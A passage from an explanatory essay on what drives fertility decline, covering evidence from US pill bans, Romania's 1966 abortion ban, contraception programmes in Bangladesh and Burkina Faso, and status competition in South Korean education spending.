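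Bailey then put in the survey figures for 1965, when only 2.9 per cent of married women were trying to conceive, but left *f* unchanged. This gave 144 births per 1,000, compared with an actual rate of 131 in 1966. So 19 of the total fall of 32 came from changes such as fewer women trying to conceive, and 13 came from fewer births among women who weren't trying. If the pill caused all of that second drop, it accounts for about 40 per cent of the total fall.

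This figure is much less secure than the comparison between states. The surveys counted women who were trying to conceive at the time of the interview, so a woman who started trying a month later and conceived quickly would count as a contraceptive failure. The result is also sensitive to small errors. The paper's rounded figures give about 142 births, not 144, which would reduce the pill's share to about 35 per cent. Couples may also have become more careful with other methods. But some women may have delayed trying for a baby because the pill made waiting easier, and the calculation does not include this effect in the pill's share.

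Even if the 40 per cent estimate is right, most of the fall came from changes in behaviour that were not due to the pill. Better-paid work for women and changing attitudes gave couples more reason to use the pill. As Bailey and Hershbein point out, the new contraceptives might have mattered little if people had not wanted smaller families.

### Fewer children or later ones

Some of the effect Bailey found was probably women delaying births, which lowers yearly births without making families smaller. The gap between states was largest among women aged 20 to 24, at about 18 births per 1,000, and close to zero among those over 35. The narrowing of the gap after 1965 doesn't show how much of the effect was delay, because it could have come from women in the states with bans starting to use the pill or from women elsewhere having the babies they had put off.

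The bans could not have changed completed family size by much. If the gap grew steadily from nothing in 1957 to 8 births per 1,000 women in 1965, it would add up to about 32 births per 1,000 women, or 0.03 of a child per woman. The total would be roughly twice as large for women in their early twenties. By comparison, completed family size in the United States fell by more than one child after the baby boom. But the bans only slowed the spread of the pill for a few years, so their effect is a poor guide to what would have happened without the pill.

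Federal family planning programmes, which started or expanded in more than 650 American communities between 1964 and 1973, provide better evidence of a lasting effect. Bailey and Hershbein summarise a separate study in which Bailey found that birth rates fell by about 2 per cent within five years of a programme's start and were still almost as low up to 15 years later. If women had only been delaying births, the rate should have recovered as they had those children later. If only poor women used the programmes, their birth rates fell by 20 to 30 per cent.

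For young unmarried women, timing may have mattered more. Several studies compared states that let women under 21 get the pill at different ages, and found that earlier access affected when women married, when they had children and how much education they got. The economist Caitlin Myers classified the laws differently and found smaller effects, although Bailey and Hershbein note that her estimates differ from earlier ones by less than the margin of error.

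The spread of family sizes also changed. Women who reached childbearing age in the 1930s and the 1970s had similar numbers of children on average, but many more of the earlier group had either none or a large family. In the later group, 35 per cent of those who married had exactly two children. If births had come at random and averaged two per woman, the figure would have been about 27 per cent. This clustering is some evidence that couples had come to aim for two, and that better contraceptives helped them stop there.

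### Romania's Decree 770

The Romanian state closed off access to nearly every modern method of birth control at once. Abortion had been legal and widely available since 1957, and it was the country's main form of birth control. By 1965 there were four abortions for every birth.

In October 1966 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, worried about the falling birth rate, issued Decree 770 without warning. It banned abortion except for older women, women with large families, and cases of rape, incest or medical danger. *Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) describes how the state enforced the decree. The government made women undergo gynaecological examinations and taxed married couples still childless after two years. The security police investigated suspected illegal abortions, and people who performed them could go to prison.

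The state also stopped importing modern contraceptives and cut local production to a minimum. It offered parents small payments. Pop-Eleches (2009), in *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility*, puts the main payment at about one month's average wage per birth and the increase in the monthly child allowance at $3. These sums are unlikely to have made many couples want another child.

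Mureşan, Hărăguş and colleagues (2008), in *Romania*, give the birth rate and the number of recorded abortions:

| Year | Total fertility rate | Recorded abortions per 100 births |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1.91 | 400 |
| 1966 | 1.90 | – |
| 1967 | 3.67 | – |
| 1970 | 2.90 | 68 |
| 1980 | 2.43 | 104 |
| 1983 | 2.07 | – |
| 1986 | 2.40 | 49 |
| 1989 | 2.20 | 52 |
| 1990 | 1.84 | 315 |
| 1991 | 1.58 | 315 |

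The birth rate almost doubled in a year. Nothing similar happened elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. Köksal and colleagues report an average rate of about 3.21 in Romania from 1967 to 1971, against 2.15 in five other communist countries. The jump was so large because Romanians had relied so heavily on abortion. A couple whose careless use of withdrawal led to a pregnancy could turn to abortion in 1965, but in early 1967 they would have a baby.

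Even so, there were only about 254,000 more births in 1967 than in 1966, less than a quarter of the roughly 1.1 million abortions that the 1965 ratio implies. Timing explains part of the difference, because a woman who carries a pregnancy to term cannot conceive again for most of a year, in which she might otherwise have had two abortions. But some couples must also have turned almost immediately to other ways of avoiding a birth.

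### How Romanians got round the ban

By 1983 the birth rate had fallen most of the way back to its level before the decree, although the ban was still in force. Some decline was likely even under the ban, because a woman who had an unplanned baby in 1967 might already have had as many children as she wanted by 1970, and the country's rapid economic development probably reduced how many children people wanted.

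Couples also turned to other ways of avoiding births. Illegal abortion became common, and even official records show more abortions than births in 1980. Many couples presumably took more care with withdrawal too, since traditional methods were still widespread in Romania decades later. In the mid-1980s the government monitored pregnant women more strictly and narrowed the exceptions. The birth rate rose from 2.07 in 1983 to 2.40 in 1986, a much smaller jump than the first.

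Women risked prison or death to avoid having another child. According to *Induced Abortion as a Family Planning Strategy in Romania*, 170 women died for every 100,000 births in 1989, the highest rate in Europe, and unsafe abortions caused 87 per cent of these deaths. These women were deliberately trying to avoid giving birth, which is hard to explain by a desire for sex and the convenience of new contraceptives. However, they may often have wanted to avoid one particular birth rather than reach a chosen family size.

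### The end of the ban

Romania's communist government fell in December 1989, and its successor immediately legalised abortion and contraception. Births fell abruptly by about 30 per cent from July 1990. A six-month delay is expected, because women who had an abortion early in pregnancy in January would otherwise have given birth from about July. Romania had 22 million people and about a million abortions in 1990.

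The fall of communism could have changed how many children people wanted, so Pop-Eleches compared Romania with neighbouring Moldova. Most Moldovans are ethnically Romanian, and their economy collapsed even further, but abortion had been legal there throughout. Births fell in Moldova too, but by less than in Romania. In other Eastern European countries where birth control was already available, the decline was gradual. The sudden drop in Romania was therefore due much more to the change in the law than to the revolution or the economy.

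The effect was largest among women with the least schooling. Their birth rate fell from 3.22 in 1988–89 to 2.10 in 1991–92, while the rate for women with secondary education fell from 1.93 to 1.38. Educated women had evidently been better at avoiding births under the ban, perhaps because they knew more about contraception or could pay for a safer illegal abortion.

Pregnancies increased even as births fell. At 1991–92 rates, women in every educational group would have had about 1.5 more pregnancies over their lives than at 1988–89 rates. Once couples could legally end an unwanted pregnancy, they seem to have taken less care to prevent one. They presumably took more care after the 1966 ban, which would help explain why it lost so much of its effect.

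### One year and a whole lifetime

Pop-Eleches measured the ban's effect on completed family size by comparing women born around 1930, who were in their late thirties when it began, with women born around 1950, who spent almost all of their fertile years under it. He used women in Hungary, where birth control stayed legal, to estimate what would have happened without the ban. The ban added about 0.5 children per woman, or 25 per cent. Pop-Eleches regards this as an upper limit on how much access to birth control can affect fertility, because few governments have restricted it so severely.

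Half a child is a large effect, but it is less than a third of the 1.77 jump in the yearly rate, which also rose because some women had children earlier. Suppose a woman wanted two children, at 25 and 29, and the ban led her to have them at 22 and 24. Both births would raise the rate in the late 1960s, but her completed family would be no larger if she then managed to avoid a third.

In Mureşan and colleagues' figures, completed family size rises even less, from 2.38 children for women born in 1935 to a peak of 2.50 for those born in 1949. This increase is smaller than Pop-Eleches's estimate partly because the women born in 1935 were only about 31 when the ban began. People probably also wanted fewer children over time, which would have hidden some of the ban's effect.

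The American bans had a much smaller effect because couples could still buy condoms and diaphragms, and the laws kept only some women from using the pill. Pop-Eleches cites estimates that legalising abortion throughout the United States in 1973 lowered births by less than 5 per cent, both in the short run and over women's lifetimes. Changes to abortion laws elsewhere in Eastern Europe lowered births by about 10 per cent. In general, restricting a method of birth control seems to raise births most when people have few substitutes and little time to find them.

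Romania's birth rate kept changing after access became legal. It kept falling to 1.30 in 1996, long after the law had changed, then rose to 1.71 by 2023, according to FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for Romania*. Romanian women averaged at most 2.5 children even under one of the harshest bans of the twentieth century. That is about one fewer than white American women would have had at the birth rates of 1900, sixty years before the pill.

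## Bangladesh and Burkina Faso: experiments that supplied contraception

Most of the people affected by the laws in Romania and the United States already wanted fairly small families. Researchers have supplied contraceptives in places where large families were still normal. In Matlab, a poor rural district of Bangladesh, births fell quickly after health workers began bringing contraceptives to women's homes in 1977. *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 14,545 households in Burkina Faso, in West Africa. The researchers made contraception free for some of the women for three years and found no clear effect on births.

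### Home visits in Matlab

A cholera research centre had been recording births and deaths in Matlab since 1966, which made it an unusually good place to measure a change in birth rates. In October 1977 the centre began sending female health workers to visit married women in about 70 villages roughly every two weeks. The workers offered pills, condoms and injections, and helped with side effects. A similar number of nearby villages had only the usual government services.

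The centre treated a block of villages rather than choosing villages at random. This kept the new service from spilling over into the comparison villages, but other differences between the two areas could also have affected the result. A 1974 census found families of similar size in both areas, which is somewhat reassuring.

Before the visits, fewer than one couple in ten used contraception. Within two years, about a third of couples in the treated villages did. For much of the 1980s, the total fertility rate was roughly one and a half children per woman lower there than in the comparison villages. Yearly rates can exaggerate the effect on lifetime births, as they did in Romania, but Dupas and colleagues cite estimates that the Matlab programme lowered lifetime births by 14 to 23 per cent.

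Births fell in the comparison villages too, though more slowly at first. Bangladesh was by then building a large national programme. According to Cleland and Potter's *Fertility Regulation* (2019), the government trained more than 30,000 literate women and posted them back to their own villages, where they handed out pills and condoms and went with women to health centres for other methods. Between 1975 and 2014, contraceptive use in Bangladesh rose from 7 to 62 per cent, and the total fertility rate fell from 6.3 to 2.3. Abortion also contributed, since the government had legalised it in early pregnancy in 1979 under the name "menstrual regulation".

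The comparison villages therefore had a weaker and later service, so the gap between the two areas may understate the effect of family planning in Matlab. But births might have fallen in both areas eventually, as more children survived, and the visits might mainly have made this happen sooner.

A World Bank study led by Cleland concluded that better child survival had created an unmet need for birth control, and that the national programme determined when the birth rate began to fall and how fast. A comparison with Pakistan, which was one country with Bangladesh until 1971, gives this some support, although the two countries differed in many other ways. In the 1960s Pakistan's government paid doctors, patients and recruiters to get intrauterine devices fitted. The payments led to widespread corruption, women with side effects got no medical help, and the programme collapsed within a few years.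 In 2012–13 only 35 per cent of married women in Pakistan used contraception, and the country had 3.8 births per woman.

### What the visits changed besides access

A health worker who comes to the door every two weeks saves a woman trips to the clinic. If a pill makes the woman feel sick, the worker can suggest another method before she gives up on contraception. The worker can also make birth control seem respectable. Cleland and Potter point out that the women in the national programme had high status because they could read, but also belonged to the villages where they worked. A mother-in-law who would object to a stranger from the city might listen to a neighbour's daughter.

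The visits may also have changed how many children people wanted. The Matlab centre gradually added vaccines and other care for mothers and children, so parents had less reason to have extra children in case one died. Couples who had assumed that the number of children was up to God might also form a preference once somebody regularly asked them about it.

Some evidence from Matlab suggests that social approval mattered. Hindus and Muslims lived in the same villages and had access to the same family planning services. In 2006 Kaivan Munshi and Jacques Myaux reported that women were more likely to take up contraception when more women of their own religion in the village were using it, while use among women of the other religion made little difference. Supply alone would not explain this difference. Similar incomes or schooling within each religious group may have contributed to it, but it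 is plausible that women were waiting to see what their own community would accept.

This makes it hard to say how much of the fall in births came from access alone. The same is true of two other successful programmes, which combined contraceptives with education or counselling. An experiment in Navrongo, Ghana, lowered births by 15 per cent, and one in Malawi lowered the share of women giving birth over two years from 9 to 5 per cent. The women in Malawi had also recently had a baby, so they may have been spacing their children further apart without planning to have fewer. In Ethiopia, where a programme provided contraceptives on credit and little else, researchers found no significant effect on births.

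### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

Dupas and colleagues set out to change only the price of contraception. They chose 100 public health centres and five villages around each, then randomly divided the centres into two groups. Women around 50 of the centres received vouchers that made all family planning services free, while women around the other 50 received vouchers for a 10 per cent discount, which was too small to make much difference. The government was considering free contraception nationwide at the time, and J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso* presents the trial as a way to predict how that would affect births.

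The women were married, lived with their husbands and were between 17 and 35. They had been pregnant 3.5 times on average and wanted six children in total, while their husbands wanted nine or more, counting children by all their wives. Cost looked like an obstacle. An implant, the most popular method, cost about $5 to insert and $4 to remove, and half the rural population lived on $250 a year or less. When the trial began in 2018, 41 per cent of the women said they could not afford contraception if they wanted it.

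Demographers would also have classed 38 per cent of them as having an "unmet need" for contraception, which in this trial meant that they did not want another child within two years but were not using a modern method. The term suggests that only a lack of supply kept these women from using contraception.

The table gives the results after three years.

| Outcome over three years | Women with a 10% discount | Estimated effect of making contraception free |
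|---|---|---|
| Had a live birth | 62.3% | −1.7 percentage points (standard error 1.2) |
| Had a pregnancy | 70.5% | −1.9 points (standard error 1.2) |
| Used modern contraception | 53.1% | 0.0 points (standard error 1.5) |
| Months of use | 9.6 | −0.3 months (standard error 0.4) |
| Used a voucher | 14.2% | +3.2 points (standard error 1.0) |

More women redeemed the free vouchers, but contraceptive use did not rise. The vouchers had mostly paid for contraceptives that women would have bought anyway. Counting only clinic visits would have made the vouchers seem to work.

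The 95 per cent confidence interval for births is

−1.7 ± (1.96 × 1.2), or from −4.1 to +0.7 percentage points

so the data are compatible with a small fall in births, or none, but not with a large one. Even a fall of 4.1 points would be only 6.5 per cent of the comparison group's rate. If it continued through ten three-year periods, from age 15 to 45, it would add up to about 0.4 of a child. Women in this part of the country have around six.

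Free contraception may have slightly reduced births in some groups. Among women who received only the voucher, without the trial's other treatments, it lowered the chance of a birth by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9. In the published appendix, Dupas and colleagues report that among couples in which neither spouse wanted a child in the next two years, free contraception raised contraceptive use by 3.9 points and lowered pregnancies by 3.7, but births fell by only 1.3, which could easily be chance. The researchers examined so many groups that a few such results would turn up even if the vouchers had no effect.

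### Village debates and a chart about child deaths

Dupas and colleagues also tested whether free contraception did little because people wanted large families for mistaken reasons. They added treatments aimed at two possible mistakes, and again assigned them at random.

Parents who think that many children will die may have extra births as insurance. Women in the trial guessed, on average, that 20 of every 100 children born in their village would die before age five. The true figure was about 10 or 11. The median guess was 10, but some very high guesses pulled the average up. Staff showed some households a chart of how child deaths had fallen in their province. Nearly everyone said they understood it, and about half said the information was new.

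Three years later, the women who had seen the chart gave almost the same estimates as the women who had not. More than a quarter of the women in the trial had lost a child, and that experience may have influenced their estimates more than a stranger's figures did. Births did not fall, but since the chart did not change what people believed, the trial provides very little evidence about what would happen if parents came to expect fewer deaths.

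The other possible mistake was about social norms. People may privately favour smaller families but assume their neighbours would disapprove. In 200 villages, residents debated in public whether many children are better than a few with good prospects, whether large families still deserve prestige, and whether modern contraception is safe. Residents of another 100 villages watched a film in which villagers argue about the same questions. They then voted in secret, and staff announced the results by age and sex so young women could learn what other young women thought. Some households elsewhere saw the film at home.

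Neither the debates nor the film changed people's views, their beliefs about their neighbours' views, or births. There may have been little to correct about family size, because 87 per cent of women had already said that times were changing and there was no norm about it. There was more disapproval of contraception itself, with almost two-thirds of women saying they thought their community objected to couples using it to delay a first birth. A single meeting is also a much weaker intervention than the years of visits in Matlab.

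### What the trial did not test

The women in the Burkina Faso trial could already get contraception. Health centres rarely ran out, and 31 per cent of the women were using a modern method at the start. Because the trial compared free contraceptives with fairly cheap ones, we can't infer from it what would happen in a place with no supply at all.

Distance may matter more than price. Women lived an average of about five kilometres from a health centre. Among those within two kilometres, free vouchers raised contraceptive use by an estimated 6.4 percentage points and lowered births by 3.2, although neither result is reliable after correcting for the number of groups examined. Vouchers don't shorten a long walk with a baby, whereas the health workers in Matlab brought contraception to women's homes.

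Three years is also short compared with a lifetime of childbearing. Girls who grow up with free contraception may come to think about it differently from women who first receive a voucher at 28. Most of the women had fewer children than they wanted, so for them the trial mainly tested whether free contraception would lead to longer gaps between births. Among women with five or more pregnancies, Dupas and colleagues found a fall in births of 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.8. The effect could therefore be somewhat larger for women who are ready to stop having children.

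The trial also ran through a health workers' strike, the COVID-19 pandemic and a rise in terrorism, and staff had to interview people in about a third of the villages by phone. These problems affected both groups about equally, so they are unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

### A radio campaign in the same country

Information seems to have done more than free vouchers. Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2026), in *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, worked with 16 local radio stations in Burkina Faso and randomly chose half to run a family planning campaign from 2016 to 2018. These eight broadcast ten short spots a day and three hour-long phone-in programmes a week about contraceptive methods and people's fears about them.

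At the end, 29.5 per cent of women in the comparison areas were using modern contraception, and the campaign had raised use by an estimated 5.1 percentage points. The share of women who believed that contraception causes sterility fell from 26 to 17 per cent. The number of children they considered ideal did not change. The campaign worked best on women who had used contraception before, many of whom used it on and off, and on women who wanted to avoid a pregnancy but were not using anything. Both groups already had a reason to use contraception, and the campaign changed their beliefs about it.

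The share of women who had given birth in the past year fell from 17.4 to 15.9 per cent. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if the campaign had no effect, and Glennerster and colleagues had not named births in advance as an outcome to test. The result is encouraging but weaker than the one for contraceptive use, which also appeared in the clinics' own records.

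Glennerster and colleagues gave radios to randomly chosen women who had none. In areas with ordinary programming and no campaign, this lowered contraceptive use by 4.6 percentage points. The fall was nearly twice as large among women with an unmet need for contraception, although the number of children they wanted had not risen. Men presented most of the programmes, and callers often condemned family planning. Hearing this apparently made some women less willing to act on their own wishes. The result suggests that social approval of contraception can affect birth rates independently of access and desired family size, much as Blanc argues for France.

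The campaign went national in January 2019, early in the voucher trial, so many women in both of its groups probably heard it. Free contraception therefore did not lower births even where people were getting better information. But we can't use the trial to estimate the combined effect of the vouchers and the campaign, compared with having neither.

### Desired fertility or family planning programmes

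The two experiments bear on an old argument among economists and demographers about how much the supply of contraception affects fertility. In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994), Lant Pritchett calculated that differences in how many children women want account for about 90 per cent of the differences in fertility between countries. Once he allowed for desired fertility, the availability of contraception explained very little more. If Pritchett was right, governments that wanted lower birth rates would do better to educate girls than to hand out contraceptives. He accepted that the Matlab visits had lowered births, but objected that they cost far more per woman than a national programme could normally spend.

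The demographer John Bongaarts and others replied that family planning programmes matter, and that surveys measure desired fertility with error. Part of the dispute is about what the 90 per cent means. Suppose that women in three countries want two, four and six children respectively, and that they all have one more than they want. Desired fertility then explains all of the difference between the countries, but perfect contraception would still reduce births by a third in the first country, a fifth in the second and a seventh in the third. A programme can therefore prevent many unwanted births even if it does little to explain why women in one country have more children than women in another.

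Measurement error could bias Pritchett's figure in either direction. If mothers are reluctant to call a child unwanted, reported desired fertility will follow actual fertility too closely, and the figure will be too high. He tried to avoid this by also using women's answers about whether they wanted another child. Random mistakes would weaken the relationship and lower the figure, though they largely cancel out in a national average.

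A programme could also change how many children women want. If the visitors in Matlab persuaded couples that three children were enough, the resulting fall in births would count as an effect of desired fertility in a comparison like Pritchett's, even though the programme had caused it.

Both sides can cite national histories. Brazil's military government had no interest in slowing population growth, but the country's total fertility rate fell from 6.2 in 1960 to 3.5 in 1986. Cleland and Potter describe how people found contraception without the state's help. Pharmacies sold the pill, a charity provided services through local authorities, and doctors got round a ban on sterilisation by performing it during caesarean sections. Kenya started a family planning programme in 1967, but it achieved little for about 15 years. In 1977–78 only 17 per cent of Kenyan women wanted to stop having children.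 By 1989, half did, contraceptive use had more than doubled to 27 per cent, and the total fertility rate had fallen from almost eight to 6.7.

Women in sub-Saharan Africa did want larger families than women elsewhere. In surveys from the late 1970s and early 1980s, the average number of children young women wanted ranged from 5.2 in Ghana to 8.3 in Senegal, while the average was never above 3.8 in 13 Latin American and Caribbean surveys. Asian governments often began promoting contraception before there was much sign that people wanted it. Bangladesh is the best evidence for the view that a good programme can start a decline in birth rates.

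Pritchett seems to be mostly right that women in Burkina Faso have so many more children than women in Brazil because they want more. Free contraception can't make a couple who want six children stop at two. But desired fertility is a poor guide to how much a programme will help people who want to avoid a birth but are afraid of the pill, live far from a clinic or worry about what the neighbours will think. According to a review that Gobbi and colleagues cite, family planning programmes have reduced births by 5 to 35 per cent, and the most effective ones combined contraceptives with child health care and intensive publicity.

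### Three explanations compared in Matlab

Contraceptives gave couples in Matlab a way to have smaller families, but do not by themselves explain why some couples wanted smaller families more than others did. To investigate this, the anthropologist Mary Shenk and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation in *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility decline* (2013), using interviews with more than 900 women in Matlab. The first is that people have fewer children because fewer children die. The second is that they respond to the costs and benefits of investing in themselves and their children, for example through schooling. The third is that they pick up a preference for small families from other people.

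These explanations overlap, so rejecting one does not establish another. Shenk and colleagues instead built statistical models from each and asked how much support the data gave them. Methods of this kind reward a model for fitting the data and penalise it for using more variables, since adding variables always improves the fit a little. A common score is

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln(*L*)

where *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and *L* is the probability it gives to the data actually observed. Lower scores are better.

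The economic models best explained both how many children women had borne and how many survived. Results from models that combined explanations also suggested that the causes worked together. These findings fit Kaplan's account, that parents spend more on each child once education pays, better than the idea that people merely copied their neighbours.

The comparison may be a little unfair to culture, though, because it is about why some women in Matlab had fewer children than others. A new idea about family size that reached every village at about the same time could have lowered births everywhere without explaining any of those differences. Schooling is also ambiguous evidence. It raises the value of a woman's time, which is an economic cause, but it also brings her into contact with teachers and friends who have small families. The study is good evidence that economic circumstances affected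 who had fewer children, but weaker evidence about what started the decline.

### Why parents want six children

Parents in Burkina Faso have economic reasons for wanting large families. In the voucher trial, 81 per cent of women and 74 per cent of men said they could not cope in old age without their children's support. Dupas and colleagues report that people describe each child as a lottery ticket, and men expected only about one child in five to send home enough money to live on.

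If each child independently has a one in five chance of being able to support the parents, the chance that at least one of *n* children can do so is

1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

| Children | Chance that at least one can support the parents |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 6 | 74% |
| 9 | 87% |

Brothers and sisters share the same parents and the same bad harvests, so their chances are not independent, and people in the trial may not have done this calculation. But a couple who reason along these lines are explicitly planning a large family, so a high birth rate doesn't show that people haven't started thinking about family size.

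Marriage and inheritance customs can make large families even more attractive. Gobbi and colleagues note that richer and healthier countries generally have fewer births, but that progress poorly predicts how far a country's births will fall. Changes in income, schooling and mortality explain at most 7 per cent of the differences between countries in how much fertility fell between 1960 and 2010. Fertility fell less than progress would suggest in most of sub-Saharan Africa, and more in parts of Asia and Latin America.

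The relationship is much stronger when countries are grouped by their traditional customs. In countries where most people's ancestors practised monogamy, changes in income, schooling and mortality explain 82 per cent of the differences in how much fertility fell. Where polygamy was the custom, they explain only 25 per cent. Within sub-Saharan Africa, the figures are 74 per cent where families traditionally divided an inheritance and 35 per cent where one heir took everything.

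Some of these high figures may be due to chance. A regression with four explanatory variables and 15 countries would explain 29 per cent (4/14) of the variation on average even if the variables were noise. Gobbi and colleagues also say that the comparison does not establish cause, since whatever led a society to adopt polygamy may have affected its birth rate in other ways.

Studies of individual families make the idea more convincing. In Senegal, wives in polygamous marriages compete to have more children than their co-wives. Where custom keeps widows from inheriting, they may depend on their children for a home. Namibia strengthened widows' inheritance rights in 2008, and one study estimates that this lowered the yearly birth rate by 24 per cent, or about one child over a woman's life.

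Giving women more money or control does not necessarily lead to fewer births under such customs. In trials in Togo, Ethiopia, Benin and Ghana, programmes that offered business training or land titles led women to have more children. We would expect this if the women wanted large families and could now better afford them.

Pensions weaken one of the main reasons for wanting many children, the need for support in old age. When Namibia expanded its state pension in the 1990s, and when Brazil raised rural pensions to the urban level in 1991, births fell by an estimated 1 to 1.3 children per woman. The voucher trial in Burkina Faso rules out a fall much larger than 0.4 children per woman from free contraception. The pensions did not make birth control cheaper or easier to get, so couples must have used methods already available to them.

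## South Korea: status competition and the cost of raising a child

In 1960 South Korean women had about six children each, as women in rural Burkina Faso do now. By 2023 the total fertility rate had fallen to 0.72, the lowest any country had ever recorded, according to Space Daily's *In 2025, South Korea's fertility rate was just 0.8 births per woman* (2026). It has since recovered a little, to 0.8 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), and 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, according to the newspaper's *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026).

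Most of the fall in South Korea's fertility rate came by 1990. In 1962 the government began a national family planning campaign, which promoted small families and offered intrauterine devices and later sterilisation. By the late 1980s more than three-quarters of married women were using contraception. The fertility rate fell to about 2.8 births per woman in 1980 and 1.6 in 1990. Incomes and schooling were rising fast at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed.

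The birth rate then kept falling. *Status Externalities and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2019) puts it at around 1.2 births per woman over the previous two decades. The government had reversed its policy by then, and in 2020 it spent 2.1 per cent of national income trying to raise births. Better access to contraception can't explain much of the drop from 1.6 to 0.72, because most couples who wanted contraception already had it.

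### Becker's trade-off

In 1960 the economist Gary Becker, who doubted that the pill had done much to lower American births, began to analyse having children as a choice that costs parents money. In 1976 he and Nigel Tomes modelled a trade-off between the number of children and the amount parents spend on each. This resembles the biologists' trade-off between quantity and quality, but parents in the model pursue what they want for their children, which need not include many grandchildren.

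In its simplest form, the couple's budget is

*c* + (*x* × *n*) = income

where *c* is what the parents spend on themselves, *x* is spending per child and *n* is the number of children. Because *x* and *n* multiply each other, each makes the other more expensive. An extra $1,000 of tuition per child costs parents of one child $1,000 and parents of four $4,000. And the more parents expect to spend on each child, the more it costs to have another.

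Suppose a couple earn $50,000 a year and are willing to spend $20,000 of it on children. Each child costs $5,000 a year for food, clothes and extra space, plus schooling.

| Schooling expected per child | Total cost per child | Children the couple can afford |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $6,500 | 3 |
| $4,600 | $9,600 | 2 |
| $10,000 | $15,000 | 1 |

The couple have the same income and the same liking for children in every row. Real parents might give up their holidays to afford a third child, so the fixed budget exaggerates the effect. They could also spend less on schooling, and the theory needs a reason why they don't.

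### Why parents keep paying for tutors

*Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that parents care how their children's education compares with that of other children. About three-quarters of South Korean schoolchildren had private lessons in 2019. Many go to private institutes called *hagwons*, where some teenagers stay until midnight. Families spend an average of 9.2 per cent of their income on each child's education. The poorest fifth spend 11.2 per cent and the richest fifth 6.9 per cent.

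If one family pays for evening maths classes, its child moves ahead of the others, so other parents have a reason to pay too. Once they all do, the children rank roughly as before, but each costs more to raise. Economists call this a status externality because the first family does not bear the costs its spending imposes on the others.

Kim and colleagues used curfews on hagwons to test whether families react to each other like this. Between 2011 and 2013, several provinces made hagwons send middle-school pupils home earlier, in some cases at 10 p.m. instead of midnight. Only about 15 per cent of students were still at a hagwon at 10 p.m. or later, and these students were disproportionately from better-off families. A curfew should therefore directly reduce spending by better-off families, but it should have little effect on poorer families unless they were responding to the better-off ones.

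Under a 10 p.m. curfew, the top 15 per cent of families by income spent roughly 9 to 14 per cent less on private education. When these families cut their spending by 10 per cent, families in the lower half of the income distribution cut theirs from about 6 per cent of their household budget to about 5.5 per cent, a reduction of about a twelfth.

The estimated response is large but uncertain. When Kim and colleagues allowed for changes that affected the whole country in a given year, the estimate stayed about the same size for low-income families but was only 1.3 times its standard error. Hagwons that lost their late classes may also have changed their prices, which would affect poorer families whether or not they cared about status. Kim and colleagues cite some independent support from studies in South Korea and China in which pupils were randomly assigned to classes and parents' spending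 responded to their children's peers.

None of this measures births, and parents of middle-school pupils have usually finished having children, so Kim and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out how the pressure to spend might affect family size.

### From tutoring to family size

In the model, a couple first choose how many children to have, from none to three. They then learn how able their children are and decide how much to work and how much to spend on education. The satisfaction they get from their children is

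*φ*(*n*) × ln(*h* − *χH*)

Here *φ*(*n*) rises with the number of children, *h* is the earning power each child will have as an adult, and *H* is the average earning power of the top 15 per cent of children. The parameter *χ* is how strongly parents compare their own children with other people's. Parents care only about how well their own children do if *χ* is zero. If it is positive, they are less satisfied when other people's children do better, and gain more from catching up.

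A made-up example shows why this affects poor parents most. If *H* is 5 and *χ* is 0.078, the value Kim and colleagues use, then *χH* is 0.39. For a child with earning power 2, the comparison raises the value of a small improvement from 1/2 to 1/1.61, or by 24 per cent. For a child with earning power 4, the value rises by only 11 per cent. Poorer parents therefore have more reason to increase their spending, although they have less income to spend.

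Kim and colleagues chose values for 11 unknown quantities, including *χ*, so that the model matched 12 facts about South Korea as closely as possible. The facts included the shares of couples with one, two or three children, spending on education, and the response to the curfews. The fitted model gave an average of 1.92 children per couple, compared with 1.91 in the survey data. The researchers then set *χ* to zero and solved the model again.

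| | With comparison | Without comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Children per couple | 1.92 | 2.45 |
| Childless couples, poorest fifth | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Education spending per child, poorest fifth | 13.6% of income | 5.0% of income |
| Education spending per child, richest fifth | 10.2% of income | 6.3% of income |

In the model, couples would have 28 per cent more children without the comparison. The model also reproduces an unusual pattern in South Korea, where richer couples have slightly more children than poorer ones (2.03 against 1.80). Without the comparison, poorer couples would have more, as they do in most countries.

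### How much weight the 28 per cent can bear

A model with 11 adjustable quantities should be able to match 12 facts fairly well, so the close fit is only modest evidence that the model is right. The estimate has also changed a good deal between versions. In 2022, Kim and colleagues estimated that fertility would be only 15 per cent higher without the comparison.

The effect of a tax on tutoring changed even more. The tax lowered births in the 2022 version because it made education more expensive, and raised them in the later version because it weakened the competition. Kim and colleagues also tried a version in which parents care about getting their children into college and places are limited. That version also fitted the data well, but in it the tax hardly affected births. Competition over schooling probably reduces births somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

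Some evidence suggests that the cost of children matters to South Korean couples. Local governments have paid parents cash for new babies since the early 2000s, starting at different times and with different amounts. The economist Wookun Kim estimated that increasing these payments by 10 per cent raised birth rates by about 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. This effect is small, but the payments are also small compared with the cost of two decades of schooling.

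There is reason to doubt how much competition over schooling explains the decline, because the birth rate also fell quickly without a booming tutoring industry. The government banned all private tutoring in 1980, and the ban was in force for most of the decade in which the birth rate fell from 2.8 to 1.6 children per woman. Some parents hired tutors secretly, so competition over schooling could still have had some effect, but the family planning campaign was also still running.

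The model also explains family size among couples in which the woman was born between 1970 and 1975, not the yearly fertility rate reported in headlines. These couples had almost two children on average, and only 2.9 per cent were childless. Even if competition over schooling reduced their average by half a child, something else must have happened for the yearly rate to fall to 0.72.

### Marriage, housing, work and gender roles

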